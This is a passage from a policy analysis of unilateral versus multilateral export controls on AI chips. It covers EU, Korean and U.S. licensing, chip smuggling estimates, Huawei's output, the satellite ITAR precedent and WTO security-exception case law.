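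In July 2026 the Korean government proposed removing the link condition and renumbering the entry 3A501.a.16, as in the EU list. It also proposed entry 4A507 for computers containing such chips and a 500 series for chip-making equipment in place of its 900 series. It expected the changes to take effect on 1 September. BKL mentions no control on high-bandwidth memory in its summary, although South Korean companies make most of this memory and the United States has controlled it since late 2024.

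The evidence for Japan and Canada concerns technologies other than AI chips. In 2024 both countries matched the American entries on quantum computers and on know-how for the newest transistors, and BIS recognised that they had done so. CSIS's account of their 2024 changes mentions no threshold for AI chips. In April 2024 Japan's trade ministry also proposed stricter checks on unlisted goods with possible military uses, and cooperation with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which are Wassenaar members.

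### One AI server, two countries of export

Two governments can list the same product and still differ on whether a buyer can have it. For example, a cloud company in Shenzhen might want to buy a server with eight Nvidia H200s. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is about the same as the H100's, so the server falls under the American entry 4A090 and the EU entry 4A507.

If the server leaves from California, the exporter applies to BIS. Under its January 2026 policy, BIS (2026) reviews the application case by case.

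If the chips are shipped from Germany, the exporter needs a licence from the German authorities. It also needs one from BIS, because the chips remain subject to U.S. rules abroad. BIS's more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States, so BIS reviews the shipment from Germany under a presumption of denial. An American exporter therefore has a better chance of approval than a German one selling the same chips to the same customer, whatever the German authorities decide.

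The result changes again if the server contains equally fast chips made without any American technology.

| | From California | From Germany, with H200s | From Germany, with chips free of U.S. technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| List entry | 4A090 | 4A507 and 4A090 | 4A507 |
| Who must approve | BIS | German authorities and BIS | German authorities |
| U.S. starting point | Case by case | Refusal presumed | None |
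| Resale by the buyer | U.S. rules still apply | U.S. rules still apply | Depends on German licence conditions |

The last row reflects a difference in legal reach. The EU regulation covers exports from the EU, goods in transit through it, and brokering and technical assistance by people or companies there. It has no general equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. German officials can make a licence conditional on the buyer's promise not to resell the server, but they have little power over a company in Shenzhen that breaks the promise. In 2024, export-control experts from EU governments discussed the onward sale of EU goods from other countries, according to the Commission's implementation report.

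The American rules are sometimes the looser ones. In July 2026 BIS (2026) eased its controls on the United Arab Emirates but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for trusted buyers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS upgrades UAE export control status* (2026) reports that Emirati government agencies and two local AI companies can receive the chips without a licence, though the companies' approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. A server sent to one of these companies from California needs no licence, but one sent from Germany still needs German permission, because the EU entry has no exception for buyers that BIS trusts.

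### General licences, end-use checks and enforcement

General licences widen the gap because they let exporters ship without separate approval for each sale. The EU's main general licence, EU001, covers ten destinations, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. The new British one also covers South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Uruguay, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated dual-use open general export licence*. A British company may therefore be able to send a listed item to Singapore under a general licence, while a French company would have to apply for permission, though general licences often exclude the most sensitive items.

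Licensing practice also differs within the EU. A Finnish general licence, in force since May 2026, lets companies export dual-use items to South Korea after notifying the Ministry for Foreign Affairs (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *New national general authorisations facilitate exports to South Korea*, 2026). The Commission reports that each country decides how to design its global licences, which accounted for 47 per cent of the value that EU governments authorised in 2024.

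End-use rules determine whether unlisted goods need a licence, such as a server full of A100s, which are below the EU threshold. Under the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if it knows of a prohibited military use or if the authorities inform it of one. Some governments go further. According to a notice on national measures (European Commission, 2026), exporters in Flanders and Wallonia need a licence even if they only have grounds for suspicion. Finland's act (Finlex) also covers unlisted goods whose use would significantly endanger national security. An exporter that only suspects a prohibited military use of an A100 server could therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another.

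EU governments refused few export licences in 2024. They issued 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 refusals, or one for every 38 licences issued. The refused exports were worth €0.2 billion, against €77.6 billion authorised. Some exporters probably never applied because they expected a refusal, but China was still the largest destination for individual licences, with 36 per cent of their value. These figures predate the EU's AI-chip entry, so they do not show how authorities treat AI chips.

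Enforcement also remains national. EU governments reported 270 infringements of export-control rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties. They can punish an exporter in their own territory, but they have a much harder time reaching a reseller in Dubai or Singapore. BIS can put that reseller on the Entity List and cut it off from American suppliers, so the reseller has more reason to worry about a server with American chips than about one that only the EU controls.

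## What a one-state control does to supply, sales and rivals

A buyer cut off by one country's export control may find another foreign supplier, pay a middleman to bring the product in, or wait for companies at home to make a substitute. The control's effect on the buyer's supply depends on how much these sources can deliver and how soon. Allies that adopt the same control shut off the other foreign suppliers, but they do less to stop middlemen and very little to stop companies in the buyer's country from making substitutes.

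### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A target country wants 100 units of a product a year. It buys 80 from the controlling state and 15 from that state's allies, and its own companies make 5. The controlling state then bans its exports to the target. In the first year, allied companies sell the target 8 more units and the target's own companies make 2 more. In each later year, allied sales rise by another 10 units and the target's own production by another 5. Middlemen in third countries divert 8 units of the controlling state's product to the target each year.

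| Units reaching the target | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From allied companies | 23 | 43 | 63 |
| From the target's own companies | 7 | 17 | 27 |
| Through diversion | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Denied, if one state acts alone | 62 | 32 | 2 |
| Denied, if the allies match the control | 85 | 75 | 65 |

When one state acts alone, the amount denied is its former sales, minus its rivals' extra sales, minus diversion. In the first year that is 80 − 10 − 8 = 62 units. The amount is smaller if the state had a smaller market share. If it had supplied only 30 units, the same expansion and diversion would have left 12 units denied in the first year and none in the second. Rivals' spare capacity matters most at the beginning. If allied companies had had idle factories and 50 extra units to sell, the first-year figure would have fallen from 62 to 20.

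The controlling state's companies sell 8 units instead of 80 whether or not the allies match the ban, so matching it does not restore their sales. It does stop allied companies from gaining at their expense. If the controlling state acts alone, by the fifth year allied companies sell the target 48 more units than they did before the ban.

The example treats all units as equal, but ten substitutes with half the performance replace only five originals. U.S. regulations account for this by requiring comparable quality as well as sufficient quantity in their definition of foreign availability. The example also keeps demand at 100. If demand grows faster than the supply of substitutes, the shortage can widen even as rivals expand. Under a matched control, the target's own companies might grow faster because they would face less foreign competition, but they might grow more slowly if the allies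 also withheld the machines and materials those companies need.

AI chips differ from most products because the foreign direct product rule lets the United States block chips made in Taiwan and South Korea without any new law there. It can therefore get much of the effect that matching allied controls would have. This was harder with chip-making machines, and Chinese plants bought heavily from Dutch and Japanese companies before those countries' rules took effect.

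### American satellites after 1999

Commercial satellites are an older case of a unilateral U.S. control, and people still disagree about how much harm it did. According to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, a CSIS commentary (Hoffner, 2020), the United States has been one of very few countries to restrict them as arms. It did so for most of the time since 1976 under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports.

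The government moved satellites to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules in 1996. Two American companies, Hughes and Loral, then allegedly helped China find out why two of its rockets had failed while carrying American-built satellites. Members of Congress feared that the same knowledge would improve Chinese missiles. Congress returned satellites to ITAR in 1999, and they stayed there until 2014.

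The American share of the world market fell soon afterwards, though estimates differ. A trade group cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) said it fell from 75 to 45 per cent in nearly two years. The Space Review gives an average of 83 per cent before the change and 50 per cent after it. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory found a share of 63 per cent for 1996–98 and 41 per cent for 2002–05.

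A fall after the rule changed does not show that the rule caused it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, the State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. Hoffner adds the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. Revenue also responds late to a rule change, because the industry records it in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered while ITAR still applied.

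By 2013, with ITAR still in force, the American share was 69 per cent, which is even harder to reconcile with a permanent loss. In Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, had called the lost market share "permanently lost". Hoffner concedes that the American share might have been even higher under looser rules.

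Estimates of the lost sales also vary widely. The 2007 study surveyed space companies, which reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of licensing problems. That was about 1 per cent of total U.S. space revenue but 17 per cent of foreign sales. The Aerospace Industries Association, whose members wanted looser rules, put the cost to satellite makers at $20.8 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*. On average, that is more than three times the survey's figure per year.

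The effect on sales to China is much clearer. The Space Review reports that after 1999 Chinese operators stopped choosing satellites subject to U.S. export rules and placed more than six orders with European and Israeli suppliers. It estimates the loss to the U.S. economy at $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Because of the control, American companies lost their Chinese customers, but China could still buy communications satellites elsewhere. The control may still have protected particular American know-how.

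European companies also tried to build satellites that American export rules did not cover. Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer, began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. In a U.S. government survey published in 2014, 257 companies, or 22.5 per cent of respondents, said the rules had led foreign organisations to avoid American space products or design them out.

Removing every American part proved difficult. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over the Alcatel product line, had dropped its ITAR-free satellites by 2013. The State Department found that the most profitable model had never been ITAR-free, because American suppliers had sent parts for it without the necessary licences. A company making advanced chips would find it even harder to avoid American technology, since it depends on American design software and machines as well as parts.

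### What American suppliers lost when customers were listed

The most careful study of business lost to more recent controls is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), which examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS restricted exports to one of their Chinese customers. The researchers collected 732 Chinese organisations from three BIS lists, including the Entity List, and identified their suppliers from a commercial database. They compared the affected suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, from three years before a listing to three years after.

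| Measure | Change for affected U.S. suppliers |
|---|---|
| Share price around the announcement | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Investment | No significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across 156 suppliers. This total measures the future profits investors expected to lose, not lost sales, though it is often quoted as the cost of export controls. It is also an average multiplied by the number of companies, so a few very large ones may account for much of it.

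Suppliers gave up more Chinese business than the rules required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared that these customers would pass goods on or be listed next. They also found 60 to 68 per cent fewer new Chinese customers. In the three years after a listing, they did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

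The Chinese companies adjusted more easily. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in US-allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues consider this only suggestive evidence that the Chinese companies bought more from these suppliers, but it is what one would expect if companies in allied countries were replacing lost American sales.

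American companies would have borne most of the cost under a shared control too, because they would have lost the same customers. The extra revenue of suppliers in allied countries, however, depends on the United States acting alone. The study covers companies listed up to 2022, mostly makers of telecommunications, transport and electronic equipment. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, which BIS now restricts for the whole of China and which have few foreign substitutes. It also does not measure the security benefit.

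### Nvidia's losses from the H20

China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the U.S. government suddenly imposed a licence requirement on them in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

In the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, a billion less than it had first expected. It also forecast $8 billion of lost H20 sales in the next quarter, which would bring lost sales to $10.5 billion in about half a year. Nvidia later recovered a small part of this by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

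These losses did little to slow Nvidia's growth. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Licensed chip sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or about 2 per cent, of the total. For the following quarter it forecast revenue of $130 billion without any sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

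Nvidia thus had growing demand outside China, which the suppliers in the New York Fed study generally lacked. When customers in other countries want every advanced chip TSMC can make, a chip withheld from China is soon sold to someone else. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had slowed it for China, and buyers with access to faster chips had little reason to want it.

### Chips that reach China anyway

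Researchers usually measure smuggled chips in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, this means dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The measure leaves out memory and software.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Its 90 per cent range is very wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods:

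- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure for allegations that may be false and for chips that may not have reached China, then raises it for smuggling that nobody detected. The result is about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is about 700,000.

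The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its range is 10 to 80 per cent. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, U.S. prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. In the other, Megaspeed's data centres appeared to hold about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips than the company had imported.

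Other estimates are of similar size but are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS. A ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents over two years. CNAS's later paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, counts six news organisations that had separately reported large-scale smuggling.

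Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with the other evidence of chip diversion, although these gaps can have innocent causes, such as goods changing hands in transit. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him.

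Matching controls in the Netherlands or Japan would not have stopped this trade, because the chips were American and mostly passed through countries that make no comparable chips. To reduce diversion, a government needs help from the transit countries or some power over companies there, which BIS sought with its November 2026 measures.

### What Chinese companies can make

Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. It is also below the 12,800 of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. The likely reason for the drop, according to Epoch AI, is that many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends on SMIC, whose process yields more working chips if each piece of silicon is smaller.

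The Ascend 950 is less far behind Nvidia's B300 when price is taken into account. The B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, assuming it sells for $40,000 and the better version of the 950 sells for $20,000. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more than arithmetic when a trained model is generating text. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so its customers get more of the rated speed in practice.

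| 2026, estimated by Epoch AI | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 per cent as much computing power. About half of Huawei's chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can supply. Another 510,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that was stockpiled before the U.S. controls of December 2024 or smuggled in since, and 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

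Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly. On an optimistic assumption about their growth, Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than Nvidia's output this year. Epoch AI's forecasts assume that Chinese companies will not have their own advanced lithography machines before the end of the decade, an assumption that is hard for outsiders to verify.

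Huawei says it has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) expects the 960 to go on sale in 2027 and still trail Nvidia's best chips.

Chinese companies other than Huawei also supply AI processors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts deliveries by all Chinese makers at 1.65 million, apparently in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei that year is 800,000, so the other companies may have supplied about half of the total. They now compete with Huawei for scarce memory.

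### Who sells to Chinese buyers

Chinese chipmakers have gained market share rapidly. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI-chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), which also puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market near zero. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) describes Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller rival, as set to dominate that market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take 90% of sales there.

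"Near zero" was no longer accurate by the autumn. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October, not far below the $3 billion that Huawei expects to earn in an average quarter. In late September a Huawei chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, although Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to establish (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips in November.

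A Chinese company's share of sales in China is also a poor measure of how much computing power the country has. If Nvidia sold nothing there, Huawei could dominate the market while its customers remained short of chips. Nvidia and AMD had asked BIS for permission to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties. Measured in H100-equivalents, that is almost four times Huawei's output for 2026, though buyers may have asked for more than they needed.

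### Two readings of the evidence

Some analysts conclude that the United States can act alone for years because it dominates the supply of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei has virtually no chance of closing the gap, and that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows. It estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures broadly support this estimate, since three million H200s equal more than three years of Huawei's current output.

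The same article overstates how far behind Huawei is. It claims that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase would bring Huawei to 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Nvidia may produce in 2028, and a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's output for 2026. Huawei is very unlikely to achieve either increase in a year.

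Critics of the controls reply that restrictions give Chinese companies customers, revenue and practice they would otherwise have struggled to get. This could matter most in software. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from years of work with leading AI developers, who find faults and bottlenecks that Nvidia then fixes. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei gets the same kind of help. Epoch AI considers this plausible but still at an early stage. DeepSeek, for example, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

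| | If U.S. dominance lasts | If controls strengthen rivals | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's computing output relative to Nvidia's | Stays very low | Rises steadily | Under 4%, and may fall when the memory stockpile runs out |
| Chinese developers | Choose Nvidia when they can | Stay with Chinese chips | Huawei's revenue is up about 60%, but developers still prefer Nvidia |
| Buyers in other countries | Keep buying American chips | Switch to Chinese or other chips | Nvidia's revenue has doubled; Huawei is exploring Malaysia and Egypt |
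| American chip companies | Replace lost Chinese sales | Have less to spend on research | Nvidia has replaced them; the average supplier in the New York Fed study did not |

The 2026 figures support the first reading on how much computing power China can get. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China. It also estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

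The second reading is mostly about later years, so low Chinese output in 2026 does not refute it. Better tests would be whether Huawei's output keeps growing after the foreign memory runs out, whether Chinese developers stay with Ascend when they can get Nvidia chips, and whether Huawei wins large orders abroad. Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, so it has little to export.

There is little sign yet that foreign buyers of AI chips are avoiding American products, since few comparable alternatives exist. The new U.S. licence requirement for chips going to countries such as Malaysia gives buyers there more reason to look for alternatives, and a supplier with a fast enough chip made without American technology could help them avoid the requirement. It is not clear that Ascend chips would do so, given BIS's warning about using them.

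### Effects of acting alone and effects of any control

China's drive for self-sufficiency, which critics often count as a drawback of unilateral controls, could also have followed from a control shared by every Wassenaar member. A shared control would still have cut off Chinese buyers and given their government a reason to support domestic suppliers. That reason might have been stronger, because the buyers would have had no other foreign suppliers.

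The drive also began well before the AI-chip controls. China set up a large national fund to invest in its chip industry in 2014. More recently, Beijing has restricted imports of American chips that Washington was willing to sell. It did so with the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume in July 2025. Mariani, in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, says it has also restricted the H200 to protect domestic industry. Forkast reports that sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, stalled because China had not approved them after the United States cleared them in May 2026.

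The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict chip controls, cites this behaviour to argue that selling more American chips would barely slow Huawei, because Beijing would reserve part of the market for it anyway. That is a reasonable inference about 2026, but it does not show what China would have done without the earlier controls. Chinese officials had seen the United States ban, permit and tax the same chip within five months, so they had good reason to treat American supply as unreliable even after controls were relaxed.

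Gains by competitors in allied countries, by contrast, depend on those countries not adopting the control. The European satellite orders are an example, and so probably is the extra revenue that the New York Fed researchers found. A unilateral control also creates the incentive to design out American parts. An ITAR-free satellite was useful only because European governments had not applied the same restrictions and would let it go to China.

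For finished AI chips, these drawbacks have been small, since few companies outside the United States and China sell comparable chips and American rules also cover the foundries that could make them. But the U.S. lead also depends on controls that other countries impose with it. SMIC cannot make denser chips largely because Dutch controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines. If the Netherlands and Japan licensed such machines freely, Chinese companies could make more and better chips, and U.S. restrictions on Nvidia would deny China less each year.

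## Whether unilateral controls are lawful, and how China answers them

A Wassenaar member that controls AI chips unilaterally does not break its commitments under the arrangement, because members may control more than the shared lists contain. But membership gives the extra controls no legal protection. None of the regimes' lists is legally binding, as SIPRI points out, so a government cannot cite one to excuse a breach of a treaty.

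Two other bodies of law matter more. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements limit export restrictions, and China, Taiwan and every Wassenaar member belong to the WTO. Customary international law limits a state's power to regulate what foreigners do abroad. China objects to the American chip controls on both grounds, although it now uses several of the same techniques.

### The ban on export restrictions

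Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, lets governments tax exports but not prohibit or restrict them through quotas, licences or other measures. Its few narrow exceptions, such as one for temporary food shortages, do not cover AI chips.

An early ruling on Article XI concerned chips. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to stop its companies from selling chips abroad below cost, and the European Community complained. A GATT panel found in 1988 that Japan had breached the article, partly because officials took up to three months to issue export licences. By the same reasoning, a presumption of refusal is surely a restriction too.

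Article I also requires that any advantage a member gives to exports bound for one country apply to exports bound for all other members. Yet an American company needs a licence to send an H100 to China and usually doesn't need one for Japan. Article X requires governments to publish trade rules promptly and administer them uniformly, which is hard to reconcile with the letters BIS used to impose licence requirements on Nvidia.

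US restrictions on chips exported from California fairly plainly breach Article XI, so the United States would need an exception. The article's application is less clear when TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan and ships it straight to China. The United States restricts that sale through its foreign direct product rule, but the chip leaves from Taiwan, and WTO panels have not decided whether a member can breach Article XI by restricting exports from outside its own territory.

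### How panels read the security exception

Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in three circumstances:

- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies "a military establishment".
- The member takes it in "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

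A separate paragraph covers action that a member takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter.

For decades governments mostly let each state decide for itself when to use this exception. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it. The United States replied that its controls covered goods with military uses, and the GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

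The first WTO panel to interpret the exception did so in 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision at all. The panel disagreed, in passages reproduced in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog. It divided the exception into parts and applied a different standard to each:

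1. The panel itself decides whether one of the three circumstances exists. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state.
2. The member chooses its own essential security interests, but in good faith. It must explain them, in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict, and it may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security.
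3. The measure must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests. Beyond that, the member judges what is necessary.

Russia lost its argument on jurisdiction but won the case, because its conflict with Ukraine was an emergency and the restrictions had a plausible connection to it.

The United States fared worse in 2022 with its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* reports its argument that a worldwide oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations. The WTO's panel report on China's complaint (2022) rejected this defence. Kobayashi's *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* explains that the panel required an emergency at least comparable in gravity to war, and a connection in time between the emergency and the measure. This test seems stricter than the "heightened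 tension" standard of 2019.

| Panel ruling | Measure | Emergency? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Russian limits on Ukrainian transit | Yes | Exception applied |
| 2020 | Saudi refusal to prosecute a broadcaster pirating a Qatari channel | Yes | No plausible connection to security |
| Early December 2022 | U.S. steel and aluminium tariffs | No | Exception did not apply |
| Late December 2022 | U.S. rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China" | No | Exception did not apply |

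The Hong Kong ruling is the biggest problem for a defence of chip controls because it concerned US relations with a part of China. The panel accepted that the United States had real concerns about Hong Kong's autonomy, but it required something close to a breakdown in relations. It noted that the two sides still traded and cooperated in many areas.

### An AI-chip control under Article XXI

To show an emergency, the United States could point to August 2022, when China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan during large military exercises, two months before the first chip rule. A panel that followed the 2019 ruling might accept this as heightened tension, but one that followed the Hong Kong ruling probably would not. By late 2026 the argument was harder to make, at least for newer rules, because the two governments had set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (AsiaOne,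 *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026) and their presidents had met in Shenzhen on the day BIS's latest rule took effect.

The paragraph on military supply may suit chips better, because it does not require an emergency. The United States would argue that chips sold to Chinese technology companies indirectly supply the Chinese military. China could reply that most of the chips are used for shopping, search and chatbots, and that a control on the whole country covers far more than trade with its armed forces. There is little case law on this point. According to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, members have so far used Article XXI only to defend measures as necessary in an emergency.

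If either circumstance existed, the rest of the test would be easier to meet. AI chips help design weapons and find weaknesses in computer networks, so a control on them is a plausible security measure, unlike a tariff on Norwegian steel.

But American officials have weakened this defence. BIS approved large sales of advanced chips to Tencent and Alibaba despite their alleged military ties. The tariff on chips bound for China and the cap on sales there could also lead a panel to suspect that the government was protecting revenue and supply at home. The November 2026 limits on renting fit the security argument better because they exempt recommender systems.

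### China's complaint and the missing appeal court

China began a WTO case, DS615, on 12 December 2022. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that China accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists claims under the GATT and the WTO agreements on services, patents and investment.

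The case has made little progress. WTO disputes begin with consultations, and after 60 days the complaining government can ask for a panel. USTR lists the dispute as pending and records only its replies to Taiwan and Russia, which had asked to join the consultations. Taiwan had cited its companies' 26 per cent share of world semiconductor revenue. In its reply to Taiwan, USTR maintained that WTO members cannot review one another's national security decisions.

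China may have held back because it could not enforce a victory. A panel report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot do so while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The United States did this with the steel rulings, which put the disputes "on hold indefinitely", according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did so again in February 2026 with a ruling on its tax credits.

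On 24 November 2026 the United States declined for the 102nd time to support a proposal, now from 132 members, to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body. It argues that the Appellate Body repeatedly created rights and obligations that members had not agreed to, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

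China has another reason to be careful, because a ruling that narrowed Article XXI would apply to its own controls on critical materials. The United States, the EU and Japan successfully challenged Chinese export quotas on rare earths in 2014, when China defended them as conservation measures rather than security measures.

America's allies are more exposed to binding WTO rulings than the United States is. China, the EU and Japan have joined an interim arrangement under which members settle appeals by arbitration, so a Chinese case against the EU's AI-chip entry or Japan's machine controls could end in a binding decision. The United States has not joined and can still keep a ruling against it from becoming final by appealing.

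### Whether a Wassenaar listing would help

Adding AI chips to the Wassenaar list would not exempt controls on them from Article XI. Nor would it satisfy the paragraph on the United Nations Charter, because the Arrangement is not a UN body and its decisions create no obligations under the Charter. Governments also have to rely on Article XXI for controls on items already on the list, but other governments have not challenged those controls at the WTO.

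The entry would still be useful evidence, because a state defending its control could show that 42 governments, including Russia, had agreed that the chip was important to military capabilities. That would help the state argue good faith and plausibility, and perhaps military supply. SIPRI describes the regimes' controls as "country-agnostic" and based on common security grounds, which makes it harder to accuse one member of disguising a trade interest.

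A shared entry would help much less to justify refusing a particular buyer, because each government makes that decision for itself. If the United States approved a chip for Japan and refused it for China, it would still have to justify the difference. A shared entry also cannot prove that an emergency exists. The EU and other governments that have copied the entries outside Wassenaar can offer similar evidence, but it is weaker because they are mostly allies.

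### Who may regulate a sale abroad

Even if trade law allowed the United States to stop its own exports, it would need some basis for regulating sales between foreigners. International law recognises several connections between a state and conduct, and they apply unevenly to a Singaporean distributor that sells a Taiwanese-made AI chip to a company in Shenzhen:

- **Territory.** A state can regulate what happens within its borders. The distributor does nothing in the United States.
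- **Nationality.** A state can regulate its citizens and companies anywhere. This covers an American engineer in China but not the distributor.
- **Effects.** Some states claim authority over foreign conduct with substantial, direct effects at home, such as a price-fixing cartel. The sale might eventually strengthen China's military, but that effect is remote.
- **Protection.** A state can act against foreign conduct that threatens its security, such as spying or forging its currency. This is the nearest fit, though governments disagree about whether it extends to ordinary commerce.

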